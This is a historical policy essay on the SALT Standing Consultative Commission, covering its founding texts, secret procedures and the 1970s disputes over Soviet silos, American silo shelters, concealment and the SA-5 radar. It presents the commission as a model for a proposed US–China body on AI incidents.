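# The SALT Standing Consultative Commission as a Model for a US–China Body on AI

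## What the commission was and how it worked

The Standing Consultative Commission was a private body of American and Soviet officials that looked after the first agreements limiting the two countries' nuclear missiles. The two governments set it up on 21 December 1972, and its members met in Geneva at least twice a year. They wrote detailed rules for carrying out the agreements and discussed each side's doubts about whether the other was complying. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed this from the Chinese side. The commission is an earlier example of two rivals keeping a permanent forum for raising doubts about each other, and its record bears on what a standing US–China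 body on AI could do.

The commission worked in secret. The fullest public account of it dates from 25 September 1979, when senators questioned Sidney Graybeal, who had led the American side until November 1976, and Robert Buchheim, who succeeded him. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains the declassified transcript and reprints the commission's founding texts. Both witnesses thought well of the commission, and the Senate was then considering a new treaty, SALT II, that would have given it more to do, which is reason to discount their judgment of its success somewhat. Their description of its procedures is easier to trust because the founding texts and the White House's instructions to Geneva support much of it.

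### The agreements it looked after

The commission came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, which opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 the two sides signed two agreements.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range ballistic missiles. A defence good enough to stop most incoming warheads would have weakened the other side's ability to retaliate, and the obvious response was to build more missiles. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. The treaty also banned missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, and it confined future early-warning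 radars to the edges of national territory, facing outward.

The Interim Agreement dealt with offensive missiles. Neither side could start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on submarines, but each one above the 740th had to replace an older launcher, which the Soviets then had to dismantle under procedures the two sides had yet to write.

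Both agreements counted launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes. Graybeal told the senators how this came about. In 1964 the United States had proposed a freeze on the missiles and bombers themselves. Checking the freeze would have required extensive inspections on Soviet soil, and Moscow gave those inspections as its reason for refusing. Graybeal suspected that the Soviets, who were behind at the time, also did not want to freeze the gap. Around 1966 American planners turned to launchers because US sensors could monitor them more easily than missiles, which can be kept in a shed. A silo takes a long time to dig and cannot be moved.

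The agreements call those sensors "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, radars and other remote instruments, which work without anyone entering the other country. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Verification relied on these instruments alone. A satellite photograph can show a silo under construction but not what the silo is for, so questions were bound to come up even if both sides complied fully.

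### Article XIII

At the first session of SALT, in 1969, both delegations agreed that a permanent joint body would probably be useful. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, an official history from May 1976, describes the body's purpose as resolving problems that would "inevitably arise". In 1979, while SALT II awaited a vote, the administration gave the Senate a nearly identical history that referred instead to problems that "might possibly arise".

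Article XIII of the ABM Treaty told the two countries to establish the commission promptly and listed seven things they would do in it:

- (a) consider questions about compliance, and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- (b) provide, voluntarily, whatever information either side thought necessary to give confidence in compliance;
- (c) consider cases of unintended interference with national technical means;
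- (d) consider changes in the strategic situation that had a bearing on the treaty;
- (e) agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems where the treaty called for it;
- (f) consider ways to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- (g) consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

The Interim Agreement did not include a separate list of the commission's duties. Its Article VI required the two sides to use the same commission under the terms of Article XIII of the ABM Treaty.

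The words about ambiguous situations in (a) were important because they meant a Commissioner did not have to allege a breach when his government saw something odd. He could describe the activity, say that it might not fit the agreement, and ask about it. The other side could then explain itself, or quietly change what it was doing, without admitting to a violation. Graybeal underlined the phrase in his written testimony and told the senators that both halves of (a) had led to exchanges in Geneva.

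Two other items are worded just as tactfully. Under (b), providing information was voluntary, so a government could stay silent without breaking a rule. Item (c) referred to "unintended" interference, which let a side complain about a blocked sensor while presuming the other's good faith. The drawback was that nothing in Article XIII obliged either side to answer a question fully.

Items (d), (f) and (g) gave the commission a much wider brief than policing old limits, as Buchheim pointed out to the senators. It even covered weapons that did not exist yet. One of the texts in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) provides that if missile defences "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them under Article XIII. In practice, the arms control scholar Gloria Duffy found, both countries used the commission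 almost solely for technical compliance issues and practical implementation measures. Everard, who quotes her in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, attributes much of this to Moscow, which wanted the commission to stick to technical details, while Graybeal and Buchheim favoured a broader reading.

### The memorandum and the nine Regulations

Article XIII did not settle what form the commission would take. Four days before the treaty was signed, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, proposed that, as a stopgap, the SALT delegations handle any consultations while the talks were in session and diplomats make arrangements at other times. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, agreed, subject to confirmation at home.

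A joint working group then drafted two documents in the last weeks of 1972, sometimes haggling over minor details. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) records a conversation on 18 December in which Graybeal and a Soviet official, V. V. Smolin, spent most of forty minutes on the title of the draft Regulations and on whether the page should carry the words "Joint Draft Text". Smolin offered to accept paragraph 8 if the Americans gave way on these points, but Graybeal replied that he had no latitude. Paragraph 8 of the final Regulations is the privacy rule, which Graybeal remembered in 1979 as very controversial, though the 1972 record does not give the paragraph's draft wording.

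The two governments signed the first document, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), three days later. Barely a page long, it made the commission responsible for three agreements: the ABM Treaty, the Interim Agreement, and a September 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, under which each side had promised to notify the other at once of certain nuclear accidents and similar events. Each government would appoint a Commissioner and a Deputy Commissioner, with whatever staff it saw fit. The commission would meet at least twice a year, in Geneva or elsewhere by agreement. Either Commissioner could also call an extra session, which had to convene as soon as possible after reasonable notice. The United States used this right in early 1975 to discuss compliance, and Graybeal recalled that the Soviets agreed without serious reservations.

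The two sides signed the second document, the Standing Consultative Commission's Regulations, on 30 May 1973 at the commission's first official meeting. It consists of nine short paragraphs. The two Commissioners took turns presiding. They told each other in advance, "when possible", what they meant to raise, but either could bring up any matter within the commission's competence at a meeting without warning. Between sessions they could send each other written or spoken messages, so questions did not have to wait for the next session. Each side paid its own costs and could bring the advisers and experts it needed, and the commission could form working groups on particular matters. If the two sides wanted a record of what they had concluded, they drew it up in English and Russian, with both texts equally authentic.

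Paragraph 8 says that the proceedings "shall be conducted in private", and that the commission "may not make its proceedings public except with the express consent of both Commissioners". Read literally, this lets the Soviet Commissioner stop the United States from publishing anything. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the 1979 hearing, read it that way and asked Graybeal whether he was right. Graybeal answered that the Americans had made clear while negotiating the paragraph that it bound the commission and gave neither Commissioner a veto over the US government, which could publish results or even proceedings if it judged that to be in its interest. He added that this reading had not yet been tested. The privacy was never total. The executive branch sent six committees of Congress the text of any understanding reached in Geneva, and the press got the opening and closing dates of each session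 and the time and place of meetings.

### Two components and their sessions

Each country's half of the commission, called a component, had a Commissioner, a Deputy Commissioner, an Executive Secretary, a deputy for the Executive Secretary, and advisers. The President appointed the American Commissioner and Deputy Commissioner. Graybeal was a civilian who had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities before he moved to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and his deputies were serving brigadier generals. The first Soviet Commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, was a general, and his deputy, Victor Karpov, was a diplomat. Everard, following Duffy, reports that the Commissioner and his military staff dominated the Soviet side of the talks.

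The American advisers came from the State Department, the office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the intelligence agencies. One of them, a senior intelligence officer, had to make sure that nothing said in the room revealed how the United States had learned what it knew. The Standing Consultative Commission's minutes (1974) of a meeting that June at the Soviet Mission list a brigadier general, a retired colonel and a lieutenant colonel alongside Graybeal.

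Most of the first eight sessions, held between May 1973 and May 1976, lasted five to eight weeks, according to the CIA's chronology. The longest, in the spring of 1974, lasted eleven weeks, while the special session of early 1975 lasted a little over two. Sessions included formal plenary meetings, smaller and less formal meetings of the Commissioners with their deputies and secretaries, and drafting groups. The Executive Secretaries also exchanged papers steadily. The venue generally alternated between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one. Both sides took such arrangements seriously. In a recollection quoted by Everard, Graybeal said that when his usual room was once unavailable and he asked the Soviets to host twice in a row, they immediately wondered what he was up to. The guest normally spoke first, so the switch would have let him raise something before they could.

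Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that compliance questions took up "only a small fraction" of the commission's discussion and that implementation took up nearly all the rest. The first big task was to write the dismantling procedures that the 1972 agreements had left unwritten. The commission finished them in June 1974, and US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed them in Moscow on 3 July. The procedures for missile launchers were designed so that bringing a dismantled launcher back into use would take longer than building a new one. They listed the physical steps required and set a deadline of four months. The Americans wrote demanding drafts, partly because the Soviets were the ones with launchers to dismantle, and Graybeal estimated that the Americans got about 80 percent of what they had asked for.

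Later the commission wrote rules for replacing ABM equipment, worked out a faster way to send the urgent notifications promised in 1971, and carried out the first five-year review of the ABM Treaty in 1977. This routine work gave the same small group of officials a reason to keep meeting even when neither side had a complaint.

### What the commission lacked

The commission had no neutral member, such as a judge, an international official or a representative of a third country. The two components took turns as chair. The commission had no voting rule, and everything it produced needed the consent of both components.

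The commission had no inspectors or sensors. Each Commissioner learned about the other country from his own government's intelligence or from what the other side chose to tell him. He also had to hold back some of what he knew. Graybeal warned the senators against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out how good American intelligence was, because he thought Soviet uncertainty about this was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

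Everard, drawing on the legal literature, notes that the commission also had no authority to decide which party was at fault, prescribe a remedy or enforce its own joint interpretations. A Commissioner could act as plaintiff, defendant or negotiator, depending on his instructions, but not as judge.

When the two sides agreed, the commission could make rules with the force of law. Graybeal described the 1974 dismantling procedures as legally binding on both countries, like any other international agreement, so failing to follow them was itself a breach. The two governments could make the commission's texts as strict as they wanted, but it could not bind either of them without their consent.

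### How a question travelled

A State Department report of July 1979, which the Senate committee printed with the hearing, describes how the United States handled compliance questions. If, for example, a satellite photographed construction that might not comply with the Interim Agreement, analysts first compared the picture with the agreement's text, under an intelligence steering group set up to monitor strategic arms limits. If they saw a possible compliance question, it went to an interagency working group under the National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and defence policy. The working group reviewed the evidence and laid out the facts and options, with or without a recommendation. Hard cases could go up to the heads of the departments. The President then decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow, and Buchheim said, "I do not make those decisions."

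Senator Edmund Muskie asked what guidelines governed the choice of questions. There were hardly any, but Buchheim offered some common-sense criteria. A question should not expose intelligence sources, be trivial, or use more intelligence effort than the subject was worth, and it had to have some connection to the terms of an existing agreement. Beyond that, he thought the process was ad hoc and probably should be.

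Senator John Glenn worried that a president who had campaigned hard for a treaty would not want to raise violations of it soon afterwards, and that doubts might be played down as they were passed up to him. Graybeal disagreed. He thought anyone who believed in arms control had the strongest reason to raise doubts early, because an unanswered doubt would fester and undermine the agreement. Both views are plausible, and Congress was poorly placed to find out which was right. Its intelligence committees could see monitoring reports but, as far as Buchheim knew, not the working group's minutes, so they had no regular way of learning which questions the group had considered and dropped.

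Once the President had decided, the Commissioner received instructions. Two sets from 1974 have been declassified. They concern dismantling and replacement procedures, but the State Department's report says that the same process guided American positions on compliance. Each was a National Security Decision Memorandum, which formally announced a presidential decision to the departments concerned, according to the Nixon Library's *Background and Purpose*. The National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner* (1974), dated 18 April, set out what Graybeal should press for and what he could concede. For example, if the Soviets refused to give advance notice of sinking old submarines in international waters, he could drop the proposal to allow it. If they still rejected any form of advance notice about replacement launchers after several weeks, he had to ask Washington again. The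 National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 272* (1974), from that September, gave him less freedom. He could discuss specific procedures as illustrations but could not propose any. Under both memoranda, the White House had to clear every substantive statement about the commission's activities.

This degree of control caused delays. The spring 1974 session opened on 2 April, sixteen days before the instructions were issued. While Graybeal waited in Geneva, two members of Kissinger's staff, Jan Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, wrote to Kissinger that the Soviets were ready to talk substance and that the delay was "something of an embarrassment". The delay was partly due to a disagreement in Washington about how much of an old missile site the Soviets should have to destroy. The staff of the Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs wanted the underground control bunkers destroyed.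 The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency were content to leave them. By the two aides' account, none of this put national security at serious risk, and the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, had probably never heard of it.

The American Commissioner delivered his statement in Geneva, and the Soviet component sent it to Moscow. According to Everard, an interagency group there made decisions by consensus and sent back written directives with positions and statements already formulated, which left the Soviet delegates little freedom to speak for themselves. Graybeal's recollections suggest they had slightly more. On the most sensitive questions, Ustinov often proposed meeting in a much smaller group, though the two men still exchanged formal statements. Ustinov also hinted that these matters went to the highest level, and Graybeal took this to mean the Politburo and the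 Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. A Soviet question likewise reached the top of the US government, by priority cable on the day it was asked.

Moscow's reply went back to the same American groups, which compared it with new intelligence and advised on whether to press further. This process could repeat over several sessions for a single question. The United States closed a question it had raised when it was satisfied with the answer, without needing a joint finding. It continued to watch the site and could raise the matter again.

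## Unexplained silos and covered silos

The two sides first raised compliance questions in the commission at the special session of January and February 1975. The Americans asked about Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design and about a rise in Soviet concealment, while the Soviets asked about shelters that the United States was putting over its own silos. In a written answer that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in 1979, Buchheim told a senator that every American question so far had ended either because the Soviets had stopped the practice or because new information had allayed the concern. New information settled the question about the unfamiliar silos. The disputes over covers ended when the side using them changed its practice, and neither government admitted to breaking a rule.

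### The III-X silos

When the two governments signed the Interim Agreement in May 1972, the Soviets had about 90 silos under construction. American analysts counted all of them as missile launchers when they estimated that the Soviet land-based force had 1,618 launchers in total. In early 1973 the Soviets began digging more silos at existing missile fields, using a new design that American officials called III-X. If these silos were for missiles, they violated Article I's ban on new launchers.

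The figures come from a Defense Department paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memo that passed on President Gerald Ford's comment that the paper "may answer responsible critics". The paper defended the administration's record, but secret minutes from the year before support much of what it said.

President Richard Nixon raised the silos with Brezhnev in Washington in late June 1973, and the two governments exchanged several notes over the next few weeks. The Soviets replied that the silos were launch-control facilities, the protected posts from which crews control and fire a group of missiles. Some people in Washington had already guessed this, but nobody could confirm it. Odeen's *SALT Intelligence* (1973), a memo to Kissinger of 19 July, shows that the CIA was trying to work out whether the Soviets could do anything early in the 18-to-24-month construction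 period to identify the silos as control posts, or to rule out their use as launchers.

The new silos had a lot in common with launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative American think tank, cited reports that the silos were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown away and suspension equipment like a launcher's.

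Through the rest of 1973 and 1974, the Soviets kept building silos of this type near their older control posts, and American analysts concluded the new ones were probably control posts too. They came to think the same of some silos that had been under construction in May 1972, so the American count of Soviet launchers had probably included a few silos not meant for missiles.

Ford reviewed the evidence with his senior advisers on 5 March 1975, three weeks after the special session ended. According to the minutes in the National Security Council's *SALT Compliance* (1975), General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the control posts would be a very expensive disguise. The Soviets had put in tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronic equipment. Carl Duckett of the CIA said that "we have always believed" the silos to be control posts. William Colby, the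 director of central intelligence, thought the Soviets might have moved the later silos closer to the old posts, "perhaps attempting to accommodate us". Because these men were speaking in private, the minutes are better evidence of what they believed than anything the administration published.

They were less sure about the future. Colby mentioned an estimate that the Soviets would need six months to tear out the equipment in one of these silos and install a missile. If the Soviets built one for every group of launchers, they would have about 150, which he called "a number which would not be trivial". By Colby's account, Senator Henry Jackson, who was holding hearings on Soviet compliance, did not dispute that the silos were control posts but wanted to know how anyone could prove that the Soviets would never use them as launchers. "We can't prove this," Colby told the president. Ford asked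 whether the United States wouldn't detect a conversion that took six months.

The Americans had proposed that the Soviets destroy the old control posts or put a new door on the silos, to remove the risk that the silos would be converted to launch missiles. Kissinger reported that the Soviets had "not been too responsive". In the commission, the Soviet component repeated that the silos were control posts and could not launch missiles. In January 1976 the Defense Department still considered the question open, because analysts had found no feature that would clearly prevent conversion and the Soviets had not agreed to add one.

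The discussions continued through 1976. In early 1977, after another review of the intelligence, the United States closed the matter on the ground that the Soviets were using the silos as launch-control posts, though it kept watching them.

The State Department's 1979 account credits this outcome to both the talks and the intelligence. The intelligence probably did more to change American minds, because the Soviets had been giving the same answer since the summer of 1973. The talks did give analysts a definite claim, repeated at several levels of the Soviet government, to compare with what they saw at the sites. The United States had asked for a physical change that would rule out missiles, but it settled for good evidence of what the silos were for and the likelihood that it would notice a conversion.

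The Heritage Foundation's study accepted that the Soviets were unlikely to risk installing some 150 illegal missiles in plain view, but objected that the State Department had not addressed whether the Soviets had properly dismantled the old control posts. If those still worked, the new silos could in theory have another purpose. This was a fair objection, and the Americans had tried to resolve the same problem by proposing that the old posts be destroyed. The study's use of numbers was weaker. It described 150 silos as already under construction, whereas the government's 150 was a projection for the entire Soviet missile force. Kissinger had told Ford that the actual number was small compared with that force.

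### Shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet complaint about American silos concerned Article V of the Interim Agreement, which barred both sides from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". But it did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The ABM Treaty contained the same ban and the same exception. To prove a breach, a government therefore had to show that a cover hindered its satellites, that the other side meant the cover to hide something, and that using such covers was not already normal practice in 1972.

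Since 1962 the United States had been putting shelters over its Minuteman missile silos during construction and modernisation. The early ones covered 300 or 700 square feet. According to the State Department, in 1973 the United States began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while modernising the silos and hardening them against attack. Between four and twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather. The shelters kept conditions suitable for curing concrete and welding.

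The Soviets objected to the shelters through diplomatic channels in 1973. Brezhnev complained to Ford at Vladivostok in November 1974, and the Soviet component brought the matter to the commission in January 1975. It argued that the shelters hid activity from satellites and that the United States should stop using them immediately. The Americans answered that the shelters were meant only to keep out the weather and so were not deliberate concealment.

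This answer addressed the shelters' purpose but not their effect. Whatever the Americans intended, a Soviet satellite could not photograph work under a roof. The exception for current practices also probably did not cover the large shelters. If they first appeared in 1973, as the State Department reported, they came after the agreement. The Defense Department paper attached to Connor's memo dates the new design to 1972 and counts eight shelters, which would make it more plausible that the exception applied.

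American officials were less confident in private than in Geneva. Kissinger told the March 1975 meeting that the shelters over the silos made him uneasy. "If we saw them doing it, all hell would break loose," he said. Brown explained that the work would go on until 1982, but the roofs could come off in daylight and good weather, leaving the silos visible for twelve hours a day at a cost of about $750,000. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the United States could do without the shelters. The deputy defence secretary, William Clements, wanted to offer the Soviets an on-site inspection, but Kissinger preferred to save that for something more important.

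By March 1975 the administration had a cheap remedy and a Secretary of State who thought the complaint had some merit, but the United States did not change the shelters for almost two more years. Graybeal, who was Commissioner for most of that time, later told the senators that this was the only "real and legitimate" compliance question the Soviets raised. His opinion carries some weight because he was quick to dismiss other Soviet questions as attempts to offset American ones.

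In early 1977 the United States reduced the size of the shelters by almost half, because both sides had explicitly confirmed that neither should cover missile silos with shelters that impeded verification. The Soviets replied that the smaller shelters still hindered their satellites. The Americans answered that they had already responded to Soviet concerns, had always complied with the agreement, and did not need to do anything more.

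A different negotiation, over the SALT II treaty, ended the practice. The treaty was going to put launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads in a separate category. Minuteman III was such a missile and Minuteman II was not, so the Soviets needed to know which silos held which. In November 1978 they told the American SALT II delegation that they had trouble telling the two apart and that the shelters made this harder. The Americans repeated that the shelters were only for protection from the weather, but said they were prepared to give them up. They stopped using them in May 1979, a month before the two governments signed SALT II.

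A common understanding attached to SALT II then barred shelters over missile silos if the shelters impeded verification by national technical means. According to the State Department's summary, the rule applied whether or not the concealment was deliberate, so a government could no longer defend a shelter by saying the weather made it necessary. The two sides could still have disagreed about whether a particular shelter impeded verification. The United States never ratified SALT II, but it had already given up the shelters.

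Analysts settled the question of the III-X silos by comparing Moscow's explanation with the tunnels and buildings they saw going in. The Soviets could not check an American explanation this way because the shelters hid the work that would have confirmed it. They could take the Americans' word or keep complaining until the shelters came down. That took about six years from their first complaint, and even then the Americans presented the change as a courtesy to both sides' verification concerns.

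### Soviet concealment and the net of 1977

The United States had its own complaints about covers. During 1974 the Soviets substantially increased their concealment of strategic weapons programmes. None of this prevented the Americans from checking compliance with the 1972 agreements, but they worried about where it might lead. At the special session in early 1975 they gave three examples and asked the Soviets to stop:

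- concealment at missile test ranges, which American analysts connected with flight tests of a new mobile missile;
- a cover that hid equipment at an ABM test range;
- covers over hull sections of missile submarines under construction.

The Soviet component replied that none of these broke the agreements and that there was no expanding pattern. It added that the submarine covers followed past practice and that American shipyards also used covers extensively.

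The president's advisers knew that much of this reply was hard to answer. Kissinger remarked on 5 March, "We build our submarines in sheds, also." Duckett noted that before SALT I the Soviets had used nets like those at the test sites, so they too could invoke the exception for current practices. Schlesinger thought the concealment violated the spirit of the agreement. Graybeal later told the senators that this spirit was "an American invention" with little or no meaning for the Soviets, who went by the letter. Colby also showed the president a photograph of a bent rubber dummy submarine. He attributed it to the Soviet liking for secrecy, and Kissinger said he did not know what it violated.

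In April 1975 American analysts concluded that some of the earlier practices had stopped and that concealment no longer seemed to be spreading. The United States closed the discussion, and its Commissioner said it would stay closed if future Soviet actions were consistent with the agreements. It isn't clear how much the complaint contributed to the change, since the Soviets denied that there had been a pattern. Removing a cover also didn't always reveal what had been under it. By the March meeting, the Soviets had taken one net off a revetment, a protective barrier. When Ford asked what this had shown, Duckett told him that it showed only the revetment, because whatever had been under the net was movable.

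A similar dispute began in early 1977, when the Americans saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. The two sides had agreed in 1972 not to enlarge their silos significantly when modernising them, and a net could hide an enlargement. The United States first raised the issue in the SALT II negotiations, where the delegations were already discussing concealment. It argued that the net could make it harder to verify compliance with the Interim Agreement, and that such covers reduced the trust on which arms limits depended.

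The Soviets maintained that the Interim Agreement's provisions did not apply. Their position had some basis, since Kissinger had told Ford two years earlier that the Soviets "did not agree to put their test range under controls". But the 1972 agreed statements partly covered test launchers. They ruled out a significant increase in their number and allowed conversions at test ranges only for testing and training. The Soviets later took the net down without changing their legal position.

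The United States did much the same in early 1977, when it reduced the size of the shelters over its Minuteman silos while insisting that they had always been legal. Neither government had to admit a violation, but each kept its own interpretation of the rule and could use it to justify covering silos again. For the American shelters, the two governments addressed this problem by negotiating clearer language for SALT II.

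American officials disagreed about whether clearer language was always an improvement. After reviewing the compliance questions in March 1975, Schlesinger concluded that the United States needed to state precisely what it meant in future agreements. Graybeal told the senators in 1979 that too much precision could invite the other side to design around a limit. He was glad that the negotiators had not defined "deliberate concealment measures" more exactly, particularly because of coded missile-test data. He thought the general wording left the United States freer to challenge Soviet conduct. It also left the Soviets freer to challenge American conduct, as the Minuteman shelters show.

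## Radars with two possible uses, 1973 to 1978

Graybeal also defended general wording in the ABM Treaty's rules on radars, and the radar disputes of the 1970s gave his view a harder test. A radar that can follow a warhead through space can warn of an attack, track satellites, measure a country's own missile tests or guide interceptors. Analysts had identified the III-X silos from the tunnels and buildings around them, but whether a radar is part of a missile defence depends largely on what its operators do with the data, and a satellite can't photograph that. AI chips and models raise a similar difficulty, since the same ones can serve many purposes.

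Both governments eventually acknowledged the difficulty in writing, agreeing that radars for missile defence, early warning, space tracking, verification and weapons testing can all track strategic missiles during normal operation (*Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, 1978; *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*, 1978).

Early-warning radars tend to use lower frequencies than radars built to guide interceptors. Lower frequencies suit long-range detection but give less exact positions, and nuclear explosions can blind radars that use them more easily. This makes early-warning radars worse at guiding interceptors, though not useless. In July 1970 the American delegation told the Soviets that their Hen House early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements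 Regarding the Treaty* (1972), the delegation added that the United States would object if the Soviets put more anti-aircraft missiles around the radars.

### The treaty's rules for radars

Article I of the ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and barred each side from providing "a base" for them. Radars would be the most important part of such a base because they take the longest to build, as the Heritage Foundation argued in *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a later attack on Moscow's record. A country that already had the right radars could leave the treaty and add launchers and interceptors fairly quickly.

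Under the treaty, reprinted as *Treaty Between the USA and the USSR* (1972), a radar counted as an ABM radar if its owner had built and deployed it for missile defence, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Under the second criterion, testing one radar could change the legal status of every other radar of the same design. Article III confined ABM radars to the permitted defence sites, and Article IV made an exception for test ranges.

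Article VI covered equipment that was not meant for missile defence. Its first paragraph barred both sides from giving such equipment the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing it "in an ABM mode". According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the concern was that a country might improve its anti-aircraft missiles and their radars until they also worked against ballistic missiles. The treaty did not limit air defences, so a country could have built a large network legally before upgrading it.

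The second paragraph of Article VI required new early-warning radars to be on the border and face outward. A radar there can detect an incoming attack, but it cannot track warheads once they pass over it towards targets inland, and an enemy can easily destroy it. Satellites can check a radar's location and direction, so this rule was much easier to monitor than a rule about the owner's intentions would have been.

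The agreed statements of 1972 added a limit on the strength of phased-array radars, whose antennas consist of many small elements. These radars steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. A radar's "potential", defined as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, could not exceed three million. A radar with an antenna of 300 square metres could therefore emit at most 10,000 watts on average. The negotiators took the figure of three million from the smaller of two large radars that the treaty allowed at a defended missile field. The State Department's 1979 compliance report, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed it, gives the area in square miles, a misprint that would make the limit about 2.6 million times looser.

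The limit did not apply to permitted ABM radars, radars at test ranges, or early-warning radars on the border. It also did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space or for use as national technical means. These last two exceptions depended on a radar's purpose and applied wherever it stood. The Soviets later cited the space-tracking exception to defend their radar at Krasnoyarsk.

The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". On 7 April 1972 the American delegation gave its own definition. A radar would meet it by taking measurements during a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same test range, or by measuring a target that the tester had launched on a strategic missile's trajectory as the target re-entered the atmosphere. The delegation exempted radars used for purposes such as "range safety or instrumentation", meaning radars that watch for stray missiles or record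 test flights.

The Soviets did not adopt this definition. But on 5 May they said that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation, and the two sides recorded this as part of a common understanding.

### The SA-5 radar

The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft system. American analysts watching Soviet ballistic missile tests in 1973 and 1974 came to believe that an SA-5 radar had tracked missiles in flight, possibly during re-entry into an ABM test range. Under the American definition, such tracking counted as testing in an ABM mode unless the radar was there for instrumentation.

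The State Department's report gives both an innocent and a suspicious explanation. The Soviets could have been using the SA-5 radar to measure exactly how their test warheads flew, which missile designers need to know. They could also have been trying to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, or collecting data for a new ABM system or one that would work against both aircraft and missiles.

The evidence counted against a serious attempt to upgrade the SA-5 itself. The department judged that an upgrade would have required much more testing, of a significantly different kind, and extensive changes to other parts of the system that American sensors would have noticed. It had seen no such changes, and no tests of the SA-5 missile against strategic missiles. This did not rule out data collection, which would not have required visible changes to the SA-5.

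Read literally, the words "of a type" in the treaty's definition meant that testing a single SA-5 radar in an ABM mode would make every radar of that type an ABM radar, including those defending Soviet cities. The Soviet Union would then have been in breach wherever it had deployed them outside a permitted area. Graybeal ranked the SA-5 first in importance to American security among the eight questions the United States raised, and called it one of the most delicate.

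The Americans raised the issue in the commission in early 1975. The Soviet component replied that no Soviet air-defence radar had been tested in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not restrict using non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation. Soon afterwards, the Americans saw that the tracking had stopped.

Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets had cited the American statement of April 1972 in their defence, and that the statement "may have hurt us". Buchheim remembered the Soviets describing their conduct in terms that fitted the statement, but without mentioning it. They did not need to, since they could rely on what they had said themselves on 5 May 1972.

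The timing suggests that the American question had some effect. The Soviets may have decided that the tracking wasn't worth a dispute, wanted to avoid drawing more attention to the SA-5, or finished what they were doing. The State Department did not claim to know why they stopped, and it kept watching for the activity to resume.

### The delay and the protection of sources

The United States raised the question more than a year after its first observations. Senator Glenn asked Graybeal whether the Americans had generally been too hesitant to raise issues. Graybeal said they had not, and that they had delayed over the SA-5 for "good and sufficient reasons". He stressed getting the facts right before making a formal complaint, and compared the decision to chess, where a player has to think several moves ahead. He also thought officials should look at American programmes first, presumably because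 a complaint about a Soviet radar could invite one about an American radar. The executive branch removed the passages around these remarks before releasing the transcript, so his published explanation is incomplete.

Graybeal warned that delay could encourage the Soviets to test American resolve. The delay would have done little harm if they were upgrading the SA-5, because an upgrade would have taken a long time and produced visible signs. But if they wanted data, they had more than a year to collect it before anyone objected.

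The Americans also had to avoid revealing how they knew what a radar had been used for. A photograph can show that a radar exists, but not that it tracked a particular warhead on a particular day. To learn that, American intelligence probably had to intercept the radar's signals. A detailed accusation could have revealed which signals the Americans were able to intercept, and the Soviets could then have changed or hidden those signals.

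Graybeal said that such considerations largely determined how the United States presented an issue, but he knew of no case in which they had stopped it from raising one and defending its position. He cited the SA-5 as a sensitive matter that the two sides had clarified without exposing sources. If American security were at stake, he added, the government could still show its photographs, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis, though it had not needed to.

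The commission's power to discuss ambiguous situations made this easier, because the Americans did not have to prove a violation. They only needed the Soviets to realise that someone had noticed. But the Soviets could answer with a bare denial, which the Americans could not always rebut without revealing more than they wanted to.

### General wording and the agreement of November 1978

Graybeal applied his argument against too much precision to the ban on testing "in an ABM mode". He thought specific quantitative limits could have weakened the ban.

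Later American agreements with Russia on defences against shorter-range missiles show what such numbers might look like. They barred tests against target missiles with speeds above 5 kilometres per second and ranges above 3,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. Under such a rule, a country can keep its targets just below the limits. A rival that suspects the targets exceed them has to measure their speed and range, and may have to reveal how well it can do so.

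Graybeal told the senators that both sides needed clear, agreed definitions of what a treaty limited, but he objected to excessive detail about how a country might break a rule.

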